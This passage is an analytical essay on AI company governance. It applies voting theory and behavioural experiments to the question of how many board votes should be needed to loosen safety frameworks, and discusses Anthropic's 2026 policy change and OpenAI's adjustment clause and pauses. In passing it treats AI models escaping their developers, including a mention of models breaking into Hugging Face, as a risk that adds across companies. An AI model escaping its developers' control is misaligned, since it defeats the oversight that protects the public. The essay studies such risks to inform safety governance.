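Other insiders seem to act the same whether or not outsiders are harmed. In a game in *Give Everybody a Voice!* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2014), four active players put about as much into a common fund when it cost three voteless bystanders money as when it benefited them.

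### A hundred voters in groups

Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) replaced Buchanan and Tullock's hand-drawn curves with simulations in *The Value of Formalism*. Their paper, published in *Public Choice* in 2015, examines what a voter should want if the community contains groups with different interests. It doesn't model outsiders, but it covers a similar case, because one of the groups can be on the losing side from the start.

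The main case has 100 voters in groups of 35, 30 and 35. The first proposal leaves an average member of the worst-off group 0.3 worse off, an average member of the middle group unchanged, and an average member of the best-off group 0.3 better off. Individuals vary around these averages and sometimes misjudge their own interests. If the proposal fails, another follows that is better for everyone, but each round of discussion leaves every voter 0.01 worse off. With a high threshold, the community goes through more rounds to reach a proposal with fewer losers.

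When proposals improved quickly, the best k was 95 for the typical voter and 99 for a member of the worst-off group. When each improvement was smaller than the one before, the best values were 82 and 88. Dougherty and colleagues were surprised that the best k differed so little between the two. The worst-off group loses more from a bad proposal, but its losses shrink over much the same range of thresholds as everyone else's, because the same votes decide whether the proposal passes.

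A member of the best-off group expects no losses under any rule, so that person only wants decisions to be easy to reach, and in this case any k up to 60 suits them equally well. Directors who expect a company to profit from looser safety rules are in much the same position.

All of this assumes that later proposals are better for everybody. Dougherty and colleagues also tried a case where they get better for some voters and worse for others. One group of 50 voters loses 0.5 on average from the first proposal and more from each later one. The other 50, in groups of 30 and 20, break even or gain slightly from the first proposal and do better with each later one.

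When the threshold k is below 40, the first proposal typically passes. Between about 40 and 50, external costs (C) rise with the threshold, whereas Buchanan and Tullock drew C as a curve that normally slopes downwards. Each additional vote has to come from someone in the two gaining groups, who will agree only after further revisions, and by then the losing group's losses have grown.

A threshold above 50 votes protects the losing group completely from external costs, because the gaining groups have only 50 votes between them and the losing group votes no. But the simulation then runs for 10,000 rounds without a proposal passing, at a decision cost of 100 per voter. Dougherty and colleagues therefore advise someone in the losing group to prefer a low threshold or no collective decision at all. The size of the decision cost depends on when they chose to stop the simulation.

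The group has that protection because it holds 50 votes. The model can be extended, though Dougherty and colleagues do not do so, by removing those votes while leaving the 50 people exposed to the decision. The remaining 50 voters then choose a threshold among themselves. Each revision suits them better, so all of them eventually approve, and no threshold blocks the proposal permanently. Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 only delays approval until the outsiders' loss is larger. That loss now rises with the threshold all the way to unanimity, whereas in the original model it stopped rising at k = 50.

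The same thing can happen on the board of seven. Suppose four directors approve a loosening as drafted, at a cost to outsiders of 3. Each further director wants one revision, and each revision adds 1 to that cost. If the talks always succeed, X is 3, 4, 5 and 6 at k = 4, 5, 6 and 7. If each extra round of talks succeeds with probability s, the figures become

3, 4s, 5s², 6s³.

Outsiders still do worse at every step when s = 0.9, ending with an expected loss of 4.4, but they do better at every step when s = 0.7, ending with a loss of 2.1. X keeps rising until unanimity only if each round succeeds more than five times in six. Whether a higher threshold helps outsiders therefore depends on how often the insiders' rounds succeed, as well as on what the insiders want.

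Dougherty and colleagues acknowledge that the voters in their model do not change their behaviour to suit the rule, and that proposals come from outside the process. In a company, the people who draft a proposal know how many votes they need and will write it accordingly. The model also follows Buchanan and Tullock in counting losses but not gains, though Dougherty and colleagues suggest that a voter might sensibly weigh both. The thresholds of 95 and 82 should not be read as recommendations for a real board, because the best thresholds fell a long way when the researchers raised the cost of each round from 0.01 to 0.1.

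The extension to outsiders adds the assumption that every revision makes them worse off. This would be wrong if the last director to agree is the one most worried about the public, who might demand a stronger safeguard or a smaller release. If each revision reduced the outsiders' loss by 1 instead of increasing it by 1, X would fall from 3 at four votes to zero at seven, and unanimity would protect outsiders as well as it protects the board. But that protection would depend on one director's concern for outsiders, and the company could lose it by replacing that director, even with the same voting rule.

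## Do insiders protect outsiders of their own accord?

A company's directors would suffer in the largest disasters too, and most of them presumably care what happens to strangers. If these reasons make them careful enough, outsiders don't need a vote.

### The roles never change

Buchanan and Tullock rely on selfish voters' uncertainty about their future roles to make them consider one another's interests. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they compare such voters to players who settle the rules of a game before playing it.

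An AI developer and the public know in advance that only the developer will make changes to its safety framework. Suppose each loosening benefits the side that makes it by 1 and harms the other side by 3. If the two sides took turns, each would lose a net 2 after two loosenings, so even a purely selfish developer would want a stricter rule. When the developer makes both changes, it gains 2 and the public loses 6, so a selfish developer has no reason to want a stricter rule.

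Buchanan and Tullock thought their argument could still hold if people moved between groups. Some outsiders join AI companies, and directors eventually leave them. But if a lottery filled seven board seats from the world's 8 billion people, each person's chance would be about one in a billion, so nearly everyone can expect to remain an outsider.

Engel and Rockenbach created something like role uncertainty in the second phase of their experiment with four active players and three bystanders. Before a new draw decided who would be active, all seven people voted on whether each active player should put 0, 10 or 20 tokens into the common fund. The result was a non-binding recommendation. Even so, in the groups where contributions hurt bystanders, active players contributed about 2.7 tokens less on average than they had before the vote, although each token they withheld cost the four of them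 a combined 0.6 tokens.

Only nine groups played this version. The vote both gave bystanders a say and hid everyone's role, so it is hard to tell which change helped. People who had been bystanders in the first phase were also much more likely to vote for zero than people who had been active, even though everyone now had the same chance of becoming a bystander. Directors voting on a safety framework do not face this uncertainty, because they already have the active role and will keep it after the vote.

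### Taxpayers who cannot vote yet

Before he worked on voting rules, Buchanan had come across fixed roles while writing his 1958 book about public debt. Boudreaux and Holcombe (2021), in *The Essential James Buchanan*, explain his argument with the example of a dam. A government borrows $25 billion at 5% interest in 2021 to build it, and repays about $108 billion in 2051. Most economists of the 1950s would have said that the people of 2021 paid for the dam, because the builders used up the concrete, steel and labour then. They would have said that the repayment in 2051 only moves money from some citizens to others, or, in the phrase of the time, that "we owe it to ourselves".

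Buchanan's reply depends on who consented. The lenders of 2021 chose to lend at a rate they found worthwhile, so they did not bear the cost of the dam. The taxpayers of 2021 did not bear it either, because the government borrowed to spare them. The taxpayers of 2051 have to pay whether or not they would have agreed. Repaying bondholders in 2051 does not cancel this loss, because they could have earned about as much by investing elsewhere.

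Buchanan accepted some public debt. If the dam still produces power in 2051, the people who pay for it may think it worth the price. He worried that today's voters would borrow too much because they could spend the money of people who had no vote yet. His remedy was a constitutional rule requiring the government to balance its budget every year, and he joined a campaign to add one to the US Constitution. Requiring a larger majority for borrowing would have done less, since the extra voters needed would also have gained by passing on the bill.

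Cato Unbound's *Reply to Buchanan* (2005) objects that a strict limit on borrowing would lead the government to buy too few long-lasting goods, such as aircraft carriers, because current taxpayers would bear the whole cost. A rigid ban on loosening safety rules could have a similar fault. Wagner (2014), in *James Buchanan's public debt theory*, finds a tension between Buchanan's insistence that only individuals choose and bear costs and his treatment of a whole generation as one actor in his claim about debt. Treating "the public" as one actor would likewise hide differences among outsiders. Some own shares in AI developers or rely on their products, and they may gain from a loosening that harms their neighbours.

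The comparison with debt is also imperfect. Future taxpayers inherit the dam along with the debt, and many of today's children will be able to vote before repayment is due, whereas reaching adulthood doesn't give anyone a vote at an AI company. On the other hand, most people whom an AI developer puts at risk are alive now and can complain, sue or lobby a legislature.

Buchanan's remedy is itself difficult because today's voters must agree to limit themselves. A board that adopts a strict limit is similarly tempted to drop it later, and can usually do so far more easily than a country can amend its constitution.

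### A director's share of the danger

The hope that directors will be careful because they are in danger themselves can be put as a condition. Let H be the total harm that everybody can expect from a loosening, s the share of it that falls on one director, and g that director's private gain. A director who considers nothing else approves when

g > sH.

Suppose loosening a safety rule adds 1 in 10,000 to everyone's risk of death, and a life is valued at $10 million. The director's own expected cost is then $1,000, so a slightly larger rise in the value of the director's shares would be enough to win approval. The expected cost to all 8 billion people is $8 trillion.

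The $10 million is a rate for small risks, close to the figures that US government agencies use. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Few people would accept certain death for $10 million, so the rate does not apply to large risks. Applying it to the whole world assumes that everyone's life counts equally, although a person living on a few dollars a day could not pay $1,000 to avoid a risk. The calculation also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance that everybody dies as no worse than 800,000 separate deaths, and puts no value on the people who would never be born.

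Different assumptions could make the $8 trillion figure much larger or smaller, but the director's share would still be one part in 8 billion as long as everyone's life has the same value.

Insiders' own exposure to a risk protects outsiders better as the danger grows. At a risk of 1 in 100, the director's own cost would be $100,000 by the same calculation, and most people would probably demand much more. There is some experimental evidence that a personal stake helps. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) had players draw on a pool that later players would inherit. Those with a 50% chance of inheriting it themselves cooperated more with later players, except when they could hear recordings of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the voices made the crowd seem larger and a personal benefit less likely.

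For harms that would not affect the directors at all, such as an attack on a distant city, s is zero and any private gain is enough for them to favor loosening the rule.

Conscience could change the result completely. Let a be the weight a director gives to a stranger's loss compared with an equal loss of the director's own. The director now approves only when

g > sH + a(1 − s)H.

If a is one in a million, the second term adds about $8 million to the $1,000. A director who gave each stranger even that little weight would turn down most private gains. This concern for strangers is a much better reason to trust insiders than their own exposure, but it works only if insiders add up the losses of billions of people they will never meet and believe that their own vote makes a difference.

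Reputation also gives insiders a reason to protect outsiders. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* (2023) reports that people who make sacrifices for future generations gain a good reputation, even when this leaves other living people worse off. Customers and recruits might likewise reward a company for keeping an expensive safety rule. But they can only reward what they notice, and a lenient reading of a rule is much harder to notice than an amendment.

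Employees with rare skills can threaten to leave, but they do not always press for caution. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive resigned. Most of those directors soon left the board, and Altman returned. The dispute showed that staff can overpower a board. Many employees also own shares that a delay could make less valuable.

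Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are also public-benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. This duty gives directors legal protection if they refuse to loosen a safety rule when loosening it would be profitable. It does less to stop them from approving such a change, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

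### Groups that could hurt people without a vote

Experimenters can test whether conscience survives a group decision. Hauser, Rand and colleagues report the most encouraging result in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). They put people into groups of five, with each group representing a generation. A group started with a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation; otherwise, all later generations got nothing. Later players could not vote or retaliate, so a selfish person would take the full 20.

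When members chose individually, 68% took no more than 10 units, their fair share. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation survived the first, and no full pool reached the fourth. Hauser and colleagues then started 20 new pools in which every member proposed an amount and everybody received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

Without the vote, any one person could ruin the pool by taking too much. That is close to k = 1 in the consent calculus, and the vote took this power away from the greedy minority. It also reassured people who were willing to hold back but not to lose out to someone greedier. The share who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88%. Voting worked somewhat less well when people had to hold back more. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by 14.6 percentage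 points.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the experiment with 415 people recruited online. The safe limit was now 40 units. Groups left a full pool 16.7% of the time without a vote and 87.5% of the time with one. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1% and 84.6%.

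Balmford and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement came from counting votes and how much from changed behaviour. They simulated applying the median rule to the amounts people had chosen without a vote. With a known limit, this raised the success rate only from 19% to 33%, compared with 90% under real voting, so most of the improvement came from people acting less selfishly. With an uncertain limit, counting alone raised the rate from 8% to 56%, and real voting raised it to 78%.

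Both experiments drew voters from a population in which many people were willing to hold back. If only 40% were willing, fewer than a third of random groups of five would have a majority willing to do so.

Sharing a decision with others can also weaken people's conscience. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people €10 to let a healthy mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment. In the working paper of the same name, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, and if anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. Of these people, 58.6% took the money, and all the groups' mice died.

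Falk and Szech explain this with a condition much like the director's. A person takes the money if its value exceeds p × c, where c is the moral cost of causing the deaths and p is the chance, as that person sees it, that their own choice decides the outcome. Someone deciding alone has p = 1. In a group of eight, p is small if others seem likely to take the money. People's choices did depend strongly on what they expected others to do. Of the 17 people who expected nobody else in their group to take the money, only one took it.

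The pattern held in a second experiment with 481 people, who could take €10 for themselves or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% took the money. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money was enough to cancel the whole group's donation, 58.3% took it. That rose to 72.1% when members chose in turn and knew what earlier members had done. Groups became more selfish when they played again after learning how the first round ended.

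For a director, p multiplies both exposure and conscience:

g > p[sH + a(1 − s)H].

If the director believes there is a 99% chance that a rival will create the same danger regardless, p is 0.01. The $8 million then shrinks to $80,000, and a private gain of $100,000 outweighs it. The belief may be correct, but a director who stands to profit from it is a poor judge of that. Some people are not swayed by this reasoning. About 18% of those who put their chance of affecting the outcome at exactly zero still refused to let the mice die, possibly because they would not take part in a killing whatever others did.

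### When more people have to agree

In Falk and Szech's groups, one person was enough to cause the harm, but boards normally need several votes to act. *Moral transgressions by groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2021) tested how the number of votes required affects people's willingness to do harm, in an online experiment with 4,680 people. Groups of three voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children and split it among themselves. Taking the money required one, two or three votes, depending on the group.

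Feess and colleagues asked some members of three-person groups how they would vote if their own vote decided whether to take money at a charity's expense. When one vote was enough, 49% would take the money, compared with 63% when two votes were needed and 78% when all three were. The charity's loss and the voter's gain were the same each time, so people evidently found the decision easier when others had agreed to it. When random votes replaced those of the other two members, the share rose less, from 50% to 67%. The effect therefore came partly from sharing responsibility with people who could have stopped the harm and partly from wanting to go along with the group.

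In a version where all three members voted at once, the share voting to take the money rose from 67% to 79% when more votes were required. But a group also needed more of those votes to take the money, so the rise doesn't mean that the stricter rule made the charity worse off. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those shares for randomly formed groups.

| Votes needed | Members who voted to take the money | Chance that a group takes it | Chance if members had voted as they did under the one-vote rule |
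|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 73% | 82% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 49% | 30% |

Unanimity still protects the charity best, though the change in behaviour offsets part of that protection. However, the members could not talk or trade votes, and every proposal was harmful, so a rule that blocked more proposals could only help outsiders. By contrast, the firms in Ellman and Pezanis-Christou's experiment had to settle on a plan and could bargain over it, and consensus did not help the outsider.

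*A rationale for unanimity in committees* argues for unanimity when members personally gain or lose from how they vote. Under majority rule, each member can leave the unpleasant vote to somebody else. Unanimity spreads the responsibility equally and can make members more honest about what they know. A director who would lose the chief executive's favour by opposing a loosening might find it harder to stay quiet if every vote counted. In Feess and colleagues' experiment there was nothing to find out, because everybody knew that taking the money would hurt the charity.

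Insiders may also go along with a harmful choice because they expect their colleagues to. Bland and Nikiforakis (2015) studied this in *Coordination with third-party externalities*. In the basic game, two players earned money only if they chose the same option. One option paid them 5 each and a passive third person 4. The other paid them 7 each, and the third person's payoff varied. In an earlier version, *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (2013), a large majority chose to earn slightly more at the third person's expense.

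The 2015 paper also reports that players tried harder to avoid a large harm than a small one, but many still ignored large harms when their own incentives favored the harmful option. People who had been considerate in a simpler task often acted selfishly in this one. Considerate players had reason to worry about choosing the kinder option, because if only one player chose it, all three people would get nothing.

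Groups can hurt outsiders even when they gain no money by it. *Anti-social Behavior in Groups*, an experiment with 2,309 people in Slovakia and Uganda, found that people deciding in groups were more likely to make everyone poorer to put their own group ahead. Being in a group caused this even without discussion. Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box* describes newer work in which 68% of people voting in a group declined to let another person have more, even though it would have cost them nothing, compared with 57% of people choosing alone.

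Voting protected later generations in Hauser and colleagues' game mainly because any member could do the damage alone without it, whereas a restrained majority could prevent the damage by voting. An AI company's board already decides by vote, so adding more votes can still block some harmful changes but cannot bring the large improvement that came from taking the decision away from individuals.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

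Experimenters assign people to groups at random, but shareholders, trustees or other directors choose a company's directors, and they could favour people who are unusually careful or unusually keen on growth. These experiments don't show which is more common at AI companies.

Balmford and colleagues' players also had little money at stake, since their bonus was at most $1. The researchers cite evidence that the size of the stakes makes little difference in such games, but no experiment offers anything like the fortune that an early shareholder in a leading AI company might make. The players were anonymous strangers who usually met only once, whereas directors put their names to decisions, work together for years and may have to defend their votes in court. Publicity should make directors more careful of outsiders, but knowing each other well may make it harder to oppose a colleague.

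Peer pressure can help if directors use it on behalf of outsiders. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of one generation punish each other, but gave later generations no such power. Groups without punishment seldom provided for the future. Groups with it did better but did not always succeed.

In laboratory experiments, the victim's loss is usually certain and known in advance, whereas directors argue about whether loosening a safety rule is dangerous at all. Balmford and colleagues' test of an uncertain limit comes closest to the directors' situation, and voting still worked well there. But their players knew that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units, and nobody can put such clear bounds on the risk from a new AI model.

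A board also cannot bind its rivals. Hauser and colleagues tried a version in which three members of each group had to follow the median of their own votes while the other two took whatever they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. The researchers compare this to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that set binding emission targets for only some countries.

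## What does the public lose when a safety rule is not loosened?

A voting rule that makes a safety framework hard to loosen also makes the framework's mistakes hard to correct. A safeguard may stop criminals from using a model to find flaws in a hospital's software, but also stop the hospital from using it to find those flaws first. Neither the hospital nor the criminals' victims have a vote on the safeguard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that AI is already helping to find medical treatments and defend against cyber threats. OpenAI profits when people believe this, but if it is even partly true, outsiders lose something whenever a needlessly strict rule keeps a model from them.

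X(k) leaves out the benefits that outsiders miss when good loosenings fail, and these missed benefits grow as k rises. The best rule for the more perceptive board of seven directors required six votes, and even that rule blocked 42% of the good loosenings.

### Two ways to lose a vote

Within a few years, critics of Buchanan and Tullock objected that requiring unanimity favours whoever likes the starting point. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher who discussed their book in *Political Argument* (1965), used the example of five people in a railway compartment not labelled smoking or non-smoking. Some want to smoke and the others object. Either outcome will displease somebody, so neither is neutral. If everyone must agree to a change, one smoker can block a ban where smoking is already allowed, and one objector can keep a ban that is already in place.

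Douglas Rae, an American political scientist, turned the objection into a calculation in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969). In the consent calculus, C comes only from decisions that go ahead against a person's interests. But Rae's voter is equally unhappy when a proposal they opposed passes and when one they supported fails. Rae concluded that simple majority rule makes these outcomes least frequent, and Michael Taylor published a proof the same year.

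The board of seven shows why. Raising the requirement from four votes to five changes the result only when exactly four directors are in favour. It then disappoints those four and pleases the other three, so a director who might be any of the seven should expect to lose by the change. Lowering the requirement to three matters only when exactly three are in favour, and again it disappoints four to please three. In general, going from k votes to k + 1 helps the average voter only if

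N − k > k,

which stops being true once k reaches half of N.

The Rae–Taylor result assumes that all voters are equally likely to favour a given proposal and that they vote independently. It leaves out decision costs and treats all disappointments as equally bad, so missing a useful product counts as much as dying in an attack. Someone who feared bad changes more than they wanted good ones would choose a higher k.

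It also applies only to people who vote. Suppose an outsider favours a given loosening with probability r, regardless of how the directors vote, and the loosening passes with probability P. The outsider's chance of disappointment is

r(1 − P) + (1 − r)P.

If r is below one half, this rises with P, so the outsider should want changes to be as hard to pass as possible. If r is above one half, they should be as easy to pass as possible. Simple majority suits voters because their own votes affect the result, but in neither case is it the best rule for an outsider, who has no vote.

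Rae returned to the subject in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), which attacks the idea that unanimity gives people a life they have consented to. Unanimity requires consent to changes, but people may never have consented to the starting point, which can get worse without a vote. If a factory puts out more smoke each year, its neighbours need its agreement under unanimity to stop the smoke. Similarly, attackers learn new methods and rivals release new models, so a rule in a safety framework that was sensible in 2024 may do more harm than good in 2026 even though its text is the same.

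Buchanan and Tullock reply that their comparison already includes the costs of inaction, since D includes the good decisions a group fails to make because its members cannot agree. The neighbours' smoke is an external cost of private choice, which gives them a reason to hand the matter to a group. If the smoke costs them more than it earns the factory, they could also pay the factory to stop, so a wasteful amount of smoke persists only where bargaining fails. This is a good answer on efficiency, but it does less to address Barry's and Rae's complaint about fairness, since the neighbours must pay for clean air when the factory never paid to pollute it.

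For an AI developer, the answer leaves out more, because C and D both measure only what voters lose. If a strict rule delays a medicine, D includes the directors' lost revenue but not the years of life that patients lose.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In Rae's model, a failed proposal leaves things as they were. Anthropic argues for its February 2026 change on the grounds that things would change even if it kept a strict rule, because its rivals would carry on.

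Under its old policy, Anthropic was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. GovAI says the company's main reason for dropping this rule was a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. Anthropic says that if it paused alone, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

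Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, its promise to protect models from theft by a state became a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals had nothing similar, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

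Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, believes the old one was doing harm even though Anthropic had never had to pause. Staff knew that declaring a model to be over a threshold could halt the company's work, so they were under pressure to find that it was not. Karnofsky felt this pressure but does not think staff made unreasonable decisions. The safeguards for the next levels were also so far out of reach that they were of little use as goals. The policy's emphasis on preventing model theft may have drawn effort away from duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. If Karnofsky is right, the public was getting less safety than the same effort could have provided.

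Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would alarm anyone into acting. A developer may lose confidence that its model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a randomised trial and doing other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at such a time might look foolish, and its rivals could use the pause to attract investors and staff. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could sometimes be right, but objects to promising it in advance.

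Some supporters go further. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a researcher known as davidad, who thinks that racing now gives most people alive today the best chance of a good outcome. Because this claim concerns outsiders' interests, it needs evidence about them.

Let a be the risk that the public avoids when a careful developer pauses, and b the risk that the pause adds by helping less careful ones. Keeping the promise to pause helps the public if

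a > b.

If a developer falls behind because it keeps a safety rule, the company loses sales. The public loses only if the companies that gain are more dangerous or if useful safety research goes undone, so falling behind does not by itself make b larger. Customers who leave Anthropic for a rival with similar safeguards add little to b. A paused developer could still study the models it already has, but not the newer ones its rivals would be building.

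How much the public lost when Anthropic dropped the promise also depends on whether the company would have kept it. GovAI already thought a pause was unlikely. According to thezvi, a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause had fallen to about 0%. If the chance was that low, the old text gave outsiders little protection, and some of them thought it gave them a lot.

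Karnofsky did not expect such a policy to make any leading developer slow down much unilaterally. Six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI halted part of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was also moving resources into safety. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

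So a leading company can stop some of its work without an agreement to protect it. It is harder to tell whether the public gained. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's November statement, OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. The competitive harm OpenAI describes is a different quantity from b.

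At least in public, rivals did not simply take advantage of OpenAI's trouble. Beaumont describes a wider push in the industry to slow down, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman had earlier suggested a coordinated safety plan might be coming. But the same series of incidents had probably frightened everybody, so the pause may not be why rivals held back.

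### The critics' replies

Rivals will nearly always exist, and at least one will usually look careless. thezvi fears that pointing to a careless rival will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping would mean giving up a lot.

The history of Anthropic's exceptions somewhat supports this. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the example of a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Its stated reason was that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". thezvi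 objects that under the third version Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold first, even if the added risk is not small.

A second complaint is about broken promises. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account. One reason is that developers must believe each other's promises if they are ever to slow down together, and a promise dropped under competitive pressure makes the next one harder to believe. An estimate of the danger from a single model would not include this harm.

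GovAI thinks that a pause might have drawn attention to the collective action problem, because it would have been expensive and therefore credible. A report in which the company called the risk unacceptable but still justified a release would not have the same effect. Karnofsky predicted the opposite, and who is right probably depends on how good the evidence of danger is when the company stops. GovAI also argues that a company that blames the lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. Anthropic could also have made less demanding promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

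### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI wrote an exception of its own into the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Another company might develop or release a system with High or Critical capability and not protect it as well as OpenAI has promised to protect its own. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but it must first:

- rigorously confirm what the other developer has done;
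- judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentions only a rival's release. The framework itself also covers development, so a model the public has never seen could justify an adjustment.

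The last condition prevents the simplest kind of race to the bottom. Two developers that both obey it cannot take turns undercutting each other, because the stricter one must keep its safeguards stronger than the laxer one's, and the laxer one has no worse rival to cite. A third developer with no such rule can still lead both to weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than its own. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the clause was a sign of a coming race to the bottom and that competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions.

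OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it gains by deciding that it has. The facts are also hard to establish. Karnofsky has argued that Anthropic should not promise to pause based on what rivals do, because a developer can seldom know how well its rivals protect their models. For the same reason, a developer should be slow to conclude that its rivals protect their models less well than it does.

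A rival's carelessness can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less obvious way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the clause's four conditions to that judgement, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

### When is a small addition really small?

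The marginal-risk argument, that other companies have already created most of the danger, works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose weak safeguards at one company create a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and strong safeguards would eliminate that chance.

| Companies with weak safeguards | Attackers need one unprotected model | Each company's own model may escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
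| The rival only | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 2% | 4% |

If an attacker can already get everything they need from a rival's model, a developer that loosens its own rule adds no risk, and refusing to loosen it only deprives legitimate users. But if the danger is that the developer's own model will break out, the rival's carelessness doesn't justify loosening the rule, because the two risks add up. OpenAI's models would have been just as likely to break into Hugging Face if every other developer had been perfectly careful.

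Most misuse falls between these cases. Two models may be good at different steps of an attack, or one may be cheaper or available to more people than the other.

Even where the argument works for one company, it can fail for the two together. In the middle column, each company can truthfully say that its weak safeguards add nothing as long as the other's are weak. But together they create the whole 2%, and they can remove it only by acting together. The people who took €10 because they expected somebody else in their group to let the mice die reasoned the same way. Under this argument, a company doesn't have to protect its model alone, but it has a strong reason to seek an agreement.

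Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose AI models create a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and one company's loosening raises that risk by a twentieth. The chance rises to 2.1%, which means 1,000 more expected deaths a year. If five companies each make three changes of this size, the chance reaches about 4.2%, which means more than 21,000 additional expected deaths a year. Each change still counts as an increase of only a twentieth, because the company compares it with a risk level that includes all the earlier changes.

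A fixed starting date would expose this. OpenAI already uses one to measure some capabilities. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares what a model can do for a novice with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model cannot make OpenAI's look harmless. The adjustment clause has no such date, and it does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. According to GovAI, Anthropic has come closer to such a requirement by promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

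Someone could test a claim of small marginal risk by giving the same dangerous tasks to people using each company's model, with its real safeguards in place, and seeing whether the second model helped them do anything the first did not. They could also keep a running total of the estimated risk from every loosening by every developer since a fixed date. To test the argument about lone pauses, they could start with OpenAI's two pauses and check whether its rivals sped up and whether its customers moved to companies with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky's experience with ASL-3 suggests that some of these answers will arrive late or not at all, and a board will then have to decide without them.

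Few people on either side would keep a safety rule merely because a company once adopted it. Even thezvi, who believes that Anthropic broke important promises, says that essentially nobody wants the company to pause for that reason alone when pausing makes no sense. Karnofsky, in turn, agrees with the critics that AI safety cannot be left to the companies. The same patient may need a treatment that a strict rule would delay and a hospital that a badly protected model could shut down. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and directors weighed such losses against each other on everyone's behalf, and the patient had no say in the weighing.

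## Should loosening a rule need more votes than tightening it?

Anthropic uses the same procedure to loosen its policy as to tighten it. But a safety rule can permit too much risk or too little, and if permitting too much does more harm, there is a case for making loosening harder. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when that case holds and how many more votes a loosening should then need.

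### When one party can set the level for everybody

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, models any activity that costs almost nothing, affects everybody, and is welcome to some people and harmful to others. His example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. A rough estimate puts the cost at $8 billion a year, cheap enough that one country suffering from heat or floods could do it alone, and every other country would have to live with the side effects.

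Each person has an ideal level of the activity, x. If the actual level is y, the person's loss is

λ(y − x) when y is above x, and

(1 − λ)(x − y) when y is below x.

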